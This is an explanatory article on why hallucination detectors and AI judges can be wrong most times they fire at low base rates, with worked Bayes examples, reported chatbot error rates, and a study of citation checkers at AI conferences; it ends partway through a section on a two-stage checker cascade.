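# Base rates and false alarms in hallucination detection: when a detector is good enough to correct output

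## Why an accurate detector can be wrong most times it fires

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. A *hallucination* is a statement by such a model that is false, or that is not supported by the source it should be based on. For example, if a model summarising a company's annual report adds that the company has 400 employees, and the report never mentions that number, the statement is unsupported even though it may well be true. Some researchers count only false statements and others count only unsupported ones, so their figures are not interchangeable.

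A *hallucination detector* is a program or model that flags suspected hallucinations. Some detectors, called *verifiers*, check each statement against evidence, such as a database or a set of documents. Others use the numerical activity inside the model while it writes, or a second model's judgement. Many work on *claims*, which are single checkable statements taken from a longer answer; a page of medical advice may contain fifty. Depending on its design, the system can respond to a flag by showing a warning, or it can change what the user reads by blocking the answer or having a model rewrite the passage.

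Whether changing flagged claims improves the output depends heavily on what share of the flags are right. A detector can judge nine claims in ten correctly and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. This can happen wherever the thing sought is rare, so doctors meet the same problem in screening tests and security engineers meet it in intrusion alarms.

### A thousand claims

Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 20 of them are wrong. The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of checked items that are hallucinations, here 2%. A detector then checks all 1,000 claims. It flags 90% of the wrong claims, so its *sensitivity* (also called recall or detection rate) is 0.90. It also flags 10% of the correct claims, so its *false-positive rate* is 0.10. Some papers report the complement, *specificity*, which is the share of correct claims that the detector doesn't flag, here 0.90.

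The detector flags 18 of the 20 wrong claims and misses 2. It also flags 98 of the 980 correct claims, and these flags are *false alarms*. *Precision*, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that mark real hallucinations. Here it is 18 out of 116, or 15.5%.

*Accuracy* is the share of all items that the detector judges correctly. This detector caught 18 hallucinations and let through 882 correct claims, so it judged 900 of the 1,000 claims correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, even though 98 of its 116 flags were wrong. Accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never flags anything scores even higher, at 98%. It is right about all 980 correct claims but finds none of the 20 hallucinations.

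The detector with 15.5% precision still carries information. A flagged claim is nearly eight times as likely to be wrong as a claim picked at random, and only 2 of the 884 claims it passes are wrong, about 0.2%. An editor with one hour for checking would do well to spend it on the 116 flagged claims, even though that means reading about five correct claims for every wrong one.

Many people find this hard to see when the same facts are given as percentages. According to *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, a paper on how people interpret medical tests, studies have repeatedly found that most physicians cannot work out the chance of disease after a positive result. In the paper's example, a mammogram has 90% sensitivity and a 9% false-positive rate, and the prevalence of breast cancer is 1%, so the chance of cancer after a positive result is about 9%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed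 in 1995 that the reasoning becomes easier when the problem is stated in counts of people.

### The formula

Write π for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate. Wrong claims make up a share π of the text and the detector flags a fraction *s* of them, so true flags make up πs of everything checked. Correct claims make up 1 − π, and the detector flags a fraction *f* of those, which adds (1 − π)f in false alarms. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags:

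precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It becomes simpler in odds, that is, the number of wrong claims set against the number of correct ones. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × s/f

In the example, the odds before a flag are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The ratio *s/f* is 0.90/0.10 = 9, so the odds after a flag are 9 to 49, the same as 18 to 98. If *s* and *f* hold steady, a flag from this detector multiplies the odds by nine in any text, but the odds before the flag vary.

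| Base rate | True flags per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 90% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 90% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 90% |

At a base rate of 10%, the odds that a sentence is wrong are 1 to 9 before this detector flags it and even afterward. At lower base rates, most flags are false. So if the model that writes the text improves and the detector stays the same, each flag becomes less likely to be correct, because there are fewer errors to find and just as many correct sentences to flag by mistake.

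Raising sensitivity hardly improves precision. If the detector in the example caught all 20 wrong claims instead of 18, precision would rise from 15.5% to 16.9%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05 instead would leave 49 false alarms and raise precision to 26.9%. Even with a very low false-positive rate, most flags can be wrong if errors are rare enough. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images and video. At a prevalence of 1%, with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of only 1%, about 48% of flags are right.

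The same problem affects language models used as detectors. *Small hallucinations, big problems*, by Kucharski, imagines a model that scans the daily news for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on a given day. The model errs 1% of the time, whether or not the event occurred. When it reports the event, the report is false about ten times out of eleven. These false alarms are hallucinations, and many hallucination detectors are language models that can produce them too.

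### An old mistake

Psychologists described this problem decades before large language models existed. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test for classifying patients is worth using only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Comparing a detector with the program that never fires and scores 98% applies the same standard, and many detectors would fail it. Meehl and Rosen also complained that nobody could make this comparison for most published tests, because base rates were "virtually never reported". Part of the problem was that people confused two probabilities. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw colleagues treat the chance of a sign given the disorder (sensitivity) as if it were the chance of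 the disorder given the sign (precision).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) describes people's tendency to ignore base rates in favour of evidence about the individual case, when they should combine the two. An earlier report of the same title (Bar-Hillel, 1977) opens with a problem that became the standard illustration. In a certain city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness identifies it as Green. Tests show that the witness names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Green. The odds before the testimony are 15 to 85, and the testimony multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives odds of 12 to 17, or a probability of 41%. In three studies with a total of 147 participants, the most common answer and the median answer were both 80%,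 which matches the witness's reliability but ignores the base rate.

People still made the error when the colours, the numbers, the wording or the order of the facts changed. Bar-Hillel argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore everything but the most relevant item. In one experiment Bar-Hillel cites, participants could choose between written arguments. One correctly explained why both facts matter, but half the participants chose the argument that only the witness counts. A flag on a sentence can lead readers to make the same error, because the flag is about that specific claim, while the base rate is about claims in general and so seems less relevant.

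Engineers ran into the problem when they began to automate alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect sensitivity, the false-positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Reducing sensitivity to 0.7 while keeping the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000 still leaves 58% of alarms real. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited mainly by its ability to suppress false alarms, and less by its ability to recognise attacks. He acknowledged that the base rates were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. Hallucinations are far more common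 than break-ins in a log file, so a hallucination detector can tolerate a higher false-positive rate, but its precision depends on the base rate in the same way.

### What the usual scores leave out

Researchers usually publish detector results as accuracy, F1 or AUC, often from a test set in which half the items are wrong. A balanced set gives good estimates of *s* and *f* with much less work, since at a base rate of 2%, collecting 500 real hallucinations would mean labeling about 25,000 claims by hand. But the precision measured on a balanced set, 90% in the top row of the table, applies only at a base rate of 50%. If the base rate in ordinary use is 2%, a reader who expects 90% precision there will overestimate it by a factor of almost six.

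Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an error of this kind in real data. Their detector looked for economic announcements by finding sudden jumps in the price of stock-index futures, and they could check every hit against official calendars. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, which all had a real announcement, the detector's precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, when 82% of the dates had a real jobs report, it was 91%. Someone who averaged those two figures would expect about 95% elsewhere. On a third group of dates, where only about one in ten had a real inflation release, the measured precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula gives with the correct base rate.

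A scaling bug made the detector fire on more than a third of ordinary days. Testing on the Federal Reserve dates could not have revealed this, because that test set contained no negatives and so no false alarms were possible. When Huang and colleagues simulated a base rate of 2%, 5% of the faulty detector's alarms were correct, compared with 88% for a properly scaled detector with a false-positive rate of 0.27%.

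Accuracy fails for a related reason. When almost everything is correct, accuracy mostly measures the share of correct items that the detector leaves alone. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example with 20 items and a detector whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6. With ten positives, accuracy and precision are both 0.6. With five, accuracy is still 0.6 but precision drops to 0.33.

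*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. Unlike accuracy, it responds to the base rate. In the same example it falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and for the detector in the table it falls from 0.90 on balanced data to 0.26 at a base rate of 2%. F1 therefore misleads mainly when it is calculated on a balanced set. On realistic data, its weakness is that it treats low precision and low sensitivity as equally bad. A detector that caught only 15.5% of hallucinations, but was right in 90% of its flags, would also have an F1 of 0.26, yet it would be much safer in a system that edits text automatically.

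Most detectors give each claim a score and flag the claim if its score exceeds a *threshold* chosen by the designer. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. Each threshold gives the detector one pair of values (*s*, *f*), called its *operating point*. The detector in the example operates at (0.90, 0.10). Plotting *s* against *f* for every possible threshold produces the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection), and *AUC* is the area under that curve. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct claim, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

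That definition does not depend on the base rate. AUC also averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones that would flag half the text. At low base rates only the far left of the curve matters, where *f* is tiny, and two detectors with equal areas can differ enormously there. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two detectors, both with an AUC of 0.8. The first gives its highest scores almost exclusively to real positives, while the second also gives high scores to many negatives. With the score distributions they chose, when each threshold is set to catch a tenth of the positives, *f* is 0.0001 for the first detector and about 0.026 for the second. At a base rate of 2%, the formula gives precisions of 95% and 7%.

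Real tools show the same gap. Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested several programs that search genomes for a class of small genes, using a set with 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity at each threshold, was 0.054, compared with about 0.008 for guessing. MiRFinder had a lower AUC, 0.772, but about twice RNAmicro's area under the precision-recall curve. Yet of the 33 genome studies with lopsided data that Saito and Rehmsmeier surveyed, 22 reported ROC curves and 4 reported precision-recall curves.

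Balanced tests are still useful for comparing detectors. By the odds formula, a detector whose *s*/*f* is 20 has higher precision than one whose *s*/*f* is 9 at every base rate between zero and one, so a balanced test can show which of two detectors, at given thresholds, raises more reliable flags. Sensitivity still has to be checked separately, because a detector that hardly ever fires can have a high ratio. AUC remains a reasonable summary of how well scores separate wrong claims from right ones when nobody has yet chosen a threshold. A paper that reports the operating point is more useful than one that reports a single score, because readers can estimate precision from *s*, *f* and a plausible base rate.

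The calculation assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same outside the laboratory, but they often change. In a comparison of image detectors by Jia and colleagues, one detector had 98.2% accuracy on one collection of generated pictures and 76.7% on another. The correct sentences in a test set may also be easier to recognise as correct than those in ordinary use, in which case *f* will be higher in practice than in the test. At low base rates, a rise in *f* causes more errors than an equal fall in *s*, because most sentences are correct.

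How precise a detector needs to be depends on what happens after it flags a claim. Based on studies of plant operators, Axelsson thought that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its signals were false, so even a detector that only warns needs some minimum precision. Jia and colleagues make a similar distinction for synthetic media, where a score may be good enough to decide what a reviewer looks at first but far too weak to support a public accusation. Acting on flags automatically requires more precision than showing them to a person. A person can look at a false alarm and leave the sentence alone, whereas an automatic system would rewrite all 98 correct claims in the example, and might spoil them, to reach 18 that need it.

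## How often deployed models are wrong, and how the rate is estimated

The 2% base rate in the example was an assumption. Measured rates for deployed chatbots range from under 1% to just over 50%, and much of that spread arises because researchers differed in what they counted and how they looked for errors.

### What developers and auditors report

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives error rates on real, de-identified ChatGPT queries. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made an error in 6.1% of answers with web search and 12.0% without it. For its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 8.8% and 12.7%. Search roughly halved the newer model's error rate, and its improvement over the older model was larger with search (2.7 percentage points) than without (0.7). OpenAI ran the models at maximum reasoning effort, so error rates were probably higher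 at the lower settings used every day.

These figures are rates per answer, and OpenAI notes that the rates per claim are far lower. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document from the same day, reports results on prompts representative of real conversations. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays and current events. The card does not specify whether this rate is per answer or per claim, but per claim is more likely because 6.1% of answers contain an error.

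Outside auditors have found higher error rates on political questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim, so the base rate more than doubles when "wrong" includes misleading claims.

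The error rate also depended heavily on the chatbot. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because IFPG ran part of the test through a developer interface. IFPG replied that it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, those two made clear errors in about 13% of their answers and the other five in under 2%. With the detector from the first section (*s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10), 58% of flags would be correct for Claude and Copilot, and 14% for the other five.

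The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a much higher figure from a study by the startup Forum AI. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and graded the answers with its own AI model. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%.

The table compares these rates with that of a balanced test set. The last column gives the example detector's precision, assuming *s* and *f* are the same in every case.

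| Setting | Unit | Share wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | item | 50% | 90% |
| Election questions, Forum AI (The Straits Times) | answer | 36% | 84% |
| Voting logistics, IFPG (NPR) | answer | 13.9% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 without search (OpenAI) | answer | 12.0% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 with search (OpenAI) | answer | 6.1% | 37% |
| All questions, clear errors, IFPG (NPR) | answer | 5.1% | 33% |
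| GPT-5.2 with browsing, five topics (OpenAI) | probably claim | under 1% | under 9% |

All these measured rates are below the 50% of a balanced set, except Grok's rate of nearly 52% on election questions. Huang and colleagues argue that this gap is close to unavoidable because developers validate a detector on whatever labelled examples they have, which nearly always come from a pool with a high proportion of what the detector is meant to find.

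### From claims to answers

Suppose that a share π of claims is wrong, that an answer contains *n* claims and that errors fall independently. The chance that every claim in the answer is right is then (1 − π)ⁿ, so

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ

With π = 1% and *n* = 30, this comes to 26%. On the same text, the base rate would be 1% for a detector that checks single claims and 26% for one that judges whole answers.

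The formula can also convert the error rate for answers into one for claims. If GPT-5.2's answers each contained 30 claims (a number chosen for illustration), an error in 6.1% of answers would mean that about 0.2% of claims were wrong. If a detector checked those claims at the example's operating point, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

Real errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two companies of the same name will get the founder, revenue and head office all wrong. If 1% of claims are wrong and answers have 30 claims, answers average 0.3 errors. If each faulty answer contains three errors, 10% of answers are faulty, compared with 26% if errors were independent. When the share of wrong claims is estimated from the share of faulty answers, assuming independence makes the estimate too low. With three errors in each faulty answer, GPT-5.2's 6.1% of faulty answers would correspond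 to 0.6% of claims being wrong.

Longer answers can also hide an improvement in accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. The 23% presumably means 23% fewer wrong claims, since a model that is already right more than 81% of the time cannot become 23% more likely to be right. On that reading, and if errors are independent, about a quarter more claims per answer would account for both numbers. The base rate of errors would then fall by nearly a quarter when measured per claim, but by only 3% when measured per answer.

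### Better models, less reliable flags

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model family, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts: factual questions typical of ChatGPT, conversations that users had flagged, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations. OpenAI warns in both documents that the absolute rates on such prompts do not describe ordinary use. They are useful for comparing models, but using them as π would greatly overstate a detector's precision.

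If a 60% cut in errors carried over to ordinary use, the base rate could fall from 5% to 2%, which would lower the example detector's precision from 32% to 16%, according to the first section's table. The drop may vary by subject, since the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer errors on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% fewer on the other two sets.

Precision may fall further than that, because the calculation holds *s* and *f* fixed. A better model probably stops making the blatant errors first, leaving subtler ones that are harder to catch. Operators who watch only the number of flags will hardly notice these changes. When the base rate falls from 5% to 2%, the example detector goes from 140 flags per 1,000 claims to 116. Flags fall by only 17% while errors fall by 60%, because most of the flags were already false alarms.

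### Correcting the flag rate

A detector's flag rate is therefore a poor estimate of the base rate. It is the denominator of the precision formula, true flags plus false alarms:

flag rate = πs + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

The example detector flags 116 claims in 1,000, or 11.6%. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 10% leaves 1.6%, and dividing that by 0.80 gives the true base rate, 2%.

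The corrected estimate is very sensitive to *f*. If the detector flags 11% of correct claims but its operators believe it flags 10%, it flags 12.6% of all claims and the correction gives about 3.2%, more than 1.5 times the true 2%. Mistakes about sensitivity affect the estimate less at low base rates. If the detector catches 80% of wrong claims but its operators believe it catches 90%, the estimate is 1.75%.

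Many published error rates are flag rates. OpenAI's 6.1% for GPT-5.2 is the share of answers that other models marked as faulty, and OpenAI says that those models may make errors too. If the checkers caught 90% of faulty answers and wrongly marked 2% of clean ones, the true rate would be 4.7%. If they raised no false alarms but caught only half of the faulty answers, it would be 12.2%. The measured improvement over GPT-5.1 also depends on the checkers. OpenAI puts it at 30%, but if the checkers wrongly marked 2% of clean answers from both models, the real reduction would be about 40%, because false alarms would add about the same amount to both rates.

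The same arithmetic helps assess whether false alarms explain the gap between Forum AI's 36% and IFPG's 5.1%. If the true rate in Forum AI's sample were also 5.1% and its grading model caught 90% of faulty answers, the grader would have to mark a third of the clean answers as faulty to reach 36%. That is a high false-alarm rate, though long answers give a grader many chances to raise a false alarm. Different questions and standards probably explain part of the gap.

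### The correction applied to AI judges

Researchers often use one language model, called an *AI judge* or "LLM-as-a-judge", to grade the output of another. Several recent papers apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to such judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set* of items that people have labelled. It also provides a confidence interval and a way to allocate labelling that narrows the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate varies in large samples if the calibration items are independent of the test items.

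*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction needs a judge that does better than guessing, so *s* must exceed *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, because it divides by that difference. For a judge with *s* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten points, compared with 1.25 points for the example detector.

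A developer who calibrates a judge once and reuses the result for several models is assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. That assumption is doubtful if newer models make subtler mistakes.

In one production system the correction failed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies AI agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation, with an AI judge checking their work. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the corrected estimate is zero or below whatever the judge's sensitivity. In other tests the judge caught about one in five kinds of defect. If it had caught each of the 23 defects independently with a probability of 0.2, the chance of flagging none would have been about 0.6%, so it probably could not detect the particular defects in that batch.

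Where the same judge does flag something, *Catching One in Five* estimates that the true defect rate is three to six times the flag rate. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the correction needs sensitivity and flag rate in the same unit. Here the sensitivity is the share of kinds of defect that the judge catches, one in five, while the flag rate is the share of conversation turns that it flags. Combining a sensitivity measured on whole answers with a flag rate per claim would be the same mistake.

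### Labelling live traffic

A team can instead estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of what the system writes in ordinary use. At low base rates, this often takes less work than calibrating the detector. To learn the example detector's *f* to within one percentage point (with 95% confidence), the team must check about 3,500 correct claims by hand, and the corrected estimate could still fall between 0.8% and 3.2%. The team could estimate the 2% error rate to within about half a point by checking 3,500 random claims from live traffic without using the detector.

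The sample must include claims that the detector passed. Checking only flagged claims measures the detector's precision but leaves out the errors it missed. In the batch with 23 defects, the detector flagged nothing, so there would have been no claims to check. Reviewers also have to be careful, because if they mark 1% of correct claims as wrong, a true error rate of 2% will look like about 3%.

A detector can still sharpen the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which starts from the error rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

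estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample)

If the detector flags a larger share of claims in the sample than in the rest of the traffic, the sample probably contains more errors than usual, so the formula lowers the estimate. False alarms that occur equally often in both cancel out. The weight λ depends on how closely the detector's flags match the human labels. For the example detector, with unlimited unlabelled traffic, the best λ is about 0.15, and the gain is roughly what the team would get from labelling 14% more claims. If the detector's false-positive rate were 1% instead of 10%, the same method would cut the variance of the estimate by more than half.

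An unreleased model has no live traffic to sample, so OpenAI simulates it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took anonymised conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled these replies automatically. As a check, it had GPT-5.4 Thinking regenerate its own replies. The rates differed from those in real traffic, and OpenAI warns that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

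The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false positives, and that these may have affected the two models unequally. A higher false-positive rate *f* for one model and a real increase in fabrication would both raise the number of flags, so someone would have to check a sample of replies by hand to tell them apart.

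## Citation checkers at scientific conferences

References are among the easiest statements in a scientific paper to check, because anyone can look up the title, authors and place of publication. Language models still invent references, and authors who write with a model's help don't always notice. A *hallucinated citation* is a reference to a work that doesn't exist or, on a broader definition, one that misdescribes a real work.

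Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. Their company, GPTZero, sells software that detects AI-written text. They listed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of the papers, and say that a human expert verified each one. One reference listed its authors as John Doe and Jane Smith. At least three reviewers had evaluated every paper. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but acknowledges a higher rate of false positives because the tool flags any citation it can't find online.

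Conferences now run such checks themselves. ICLR (2026), another large AI conference, describes its checker in a retrospective on its review process. The system extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. ICLR says it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a real paper in another language if the submitting authors had translated its title into English. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, therefore looked at the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked all of them again by hand. ICLR rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had reviewed it, and authors could appeal. ACL, a conference on language processing, used a similar process in 2026 and found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work.

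### How HALLMARK tests the checkers

ICLR did not publish its checker's false-positive rate. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) measured the false-positive rates of many other checkers on the same set of 2,526 references, 1,036 correct and 1,490 hallucinated. Most of the correct references come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and cite papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues kept an entry only if they found its title in at least two databases with matching authors and venue.

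Kim and colleagues made most of the hallucinated entries by altering real ones, for instance by swapping in another paper's authors or a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) that leads nowhere. They generated others with language models, wrote some by hand to evade particular checks, and took 108 from real papers. The entries cover 14 types of error. The easiest to check include placeholder authors and future publication dates. The hardest include titles that are off by a word, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", and complete inventions with realistic details.

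The benchmark spreads these types fairly evenly, but real errors are less evenly distributed. Of 72 real hallucinated citations that Kim and colleagues classified, 40 were complete inventions. GPT-5.1 catches 93% of complete inventions in the benchmark but only 58% of near-miss titles, so its overall benchmark sensitivity of 84% may somewhat understate its sensitivity in ordinary use.

The main comparison tests thirteen tools on 1,119 of the entries, 54% of which are hallucinated. One tool only checks whether the DOI works. The other twelve are language models that received one prompt per reference and had no access to databases, so they had to rely on what they learned in training.

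### The ranking reverses at a low base rate

False-positive rates ranged from 0.043 for the DOI check to 0.702 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The last column of the table gives the precision calculated for a base rate of 2%, the value Kim and colleagues use for conference submissions.

| Checker | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 on the test set | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI check | 0.218 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 9% |
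| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 0.627 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 0.890 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 0.893 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 0.766 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 0.727 | 3% |

In a paper with 49 correct references and one invented reference, GPT-5.1 would flag about 20 of the correct ones, Opus 4.7 seven or eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro two or three. But Gemini would miss the invented reference more than half the time.

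GPT-5.1 has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the test set, although at a 2% base rate a flag from Gemini is four times as likely to be right. More than half of the test entries are hallucinated, so Gemini's many misses lower its F1 more than false alarms lower GPT-5.1's. A program that flagged every entry in this test set would have an F1 of 0.70, higher than Gemini's and just below DeepSeek-V3.2's. At a 2% base rate, Gemini's F1 would be 0.24 and GPT-5.1's would be 0.08.

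The same thing happened with a single model when Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in May and again in September 2026, using the same prompt and settings. Its sensitivity rose from 0.752 to 0.906 and its false-positive rate from 0.072 to 0.154. F1 improved from 0.830 to 0.890, but precision at a 2% base rate fell from 18% to 11%. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to the hosted service behind the model's name. A checker that a conference tested in spring could therefore perform noticeably differently by autumn.

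The 2% base rate is probably too high. GPTZero's 53 papers are about 1% of those it scanned. If papers average 50 references each, the 100 published cases are 0.04% of all references. GPTZero says it found hundreds in total, which would still be well under 1%. Kim and colleagues report a measured prevalence on real submissions that was indistinguishable from zero. At a base rate of 0.5%, only 3% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right.

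### Where the false alarms come from

Access to databases often made false alarms more common in these tests. When GPT-5.1 could make up to five lookups per reference, its sensitivity rose from 0.837 to 0.967 and its false-positive rate from 0.411 to 0.478. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 0.127 to 0.431 when it had a reference checker as a tool. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match for it. No database is complete, so a real paper is often missing from at least one.

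To isolate this effect, they removed the language model and applied fixed rules to lookups in three databases: Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Flagging a reference when any one of the three lacked its title gave a false-positive rate of 0.729. Flagging only when all three lacked it gave 0.049. The stricter rule raises precision at a 2% base rate from about 2% to 9%, but it lowers sensitivity from 0.835 to 0.251, because the databases still contain the title of a real paper when a citation lists the wrong authors or venue. A checker can recover much of the lost sensitivity by also flagging references that contradict the record it finds. Reizinger's tool bibtex-updater does this and reaches a sensitivity of 0.820 with a false-positive rate of 0.051.

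A lookup that fails for technical reasons can also cause a false alarm if the checker treats it as a missing record. In one run of bibtex-updater, 54% of entries had at least one lookup that never completed. Proper credentials and slower requests cut this to 10%.

False alarms are much rarer where the databases cover the literature well. Kim and colleagues also tested journal-article references that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews in many fields. GPT-5.1 using bibtex-updater wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct references in that test, compared with 47% in the main test.

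A paper published after a model's training data ends is as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one, unless it can look the paper up. On 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 0.411 to 0.759, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.146 to 0.763. The rates for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. Those two models may have seen some of these papers in training, but Opus also accepted 84% of the real papers whose authors it couldn't name from the title. Fifteen of eighteen checkers flagged all 35 preprints from February 2026. New submissions cite a lot of recent work, so most of these models probably have higher false-positive rates in actual use than the table shows.

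Kim and colleagues reminded the models of their training cutoff and asked them to answer "uncertain" when in doubt. GPT-5.1 then raised no false alarms on the newer papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the newer references and 53% of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" for about half of the newer references and 9% of the older ones, and its false-positive rate on the newer papers fell from 18.6% to 9.7%.

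Even wording changes unrelated to dates affect error rates. On a sample of 150 entries, a terser prompt cut GPT-5.1's false-positive rate from 0.580 to 0.212 and its sensitivity from 0.914 to 0.720. A prompt encouraging abstention lowered Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate to 0.015, which would give a precision of about 48% at a 2% base rate. The 0.015 rate must reflect a single false alarm among fewer than 70 correct entries, so it is weak evidence. The ranking of the models hardly changed between prompts.

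Some disputed flags are false alarms only under certain definitions. ICML, a third large AI conference, tells its area chairs to treat a reference as hallucinated if they can find no work with a similar title. A real but incorrect venue does not count as a hallucination, and neither does an author list swapped with another paper's, which ICML calls a common error in reference files. Shmatko and colleagues do count combinations of real sources as hallucinations. One entry on their list combines one real paper's title with another's authors, year and conference, and it would probably pass under ICML's rules.

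In four of the benchmark's 14 error types, the citation refers to a real work but describes it inaccurately, for example by giving the wrong venue or leaving out authors. These types make up 27% of the hallucinated entries in a second public test set. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on those entries as false alarms, 16 of 20 checkers changed rank and a different checker came first. A conference therefore has to decide whether such entries count as hallucinated before it can measure a false-positive rate.

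### A cascade of two checkers

The best results came from a *cascade*, in which a first checker that needs little compute settles the clear cases and passes only the rest to a language model. The first stage, bibtex-updater, looks for obvious faults, such as a broken DOI or a future date, then searches several databases for the title and first author. It scores each record it finds, weighting title similarity at 70% and author overlap at 30%, and compares the best match with the reference field by field. It then labels the reference "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain".

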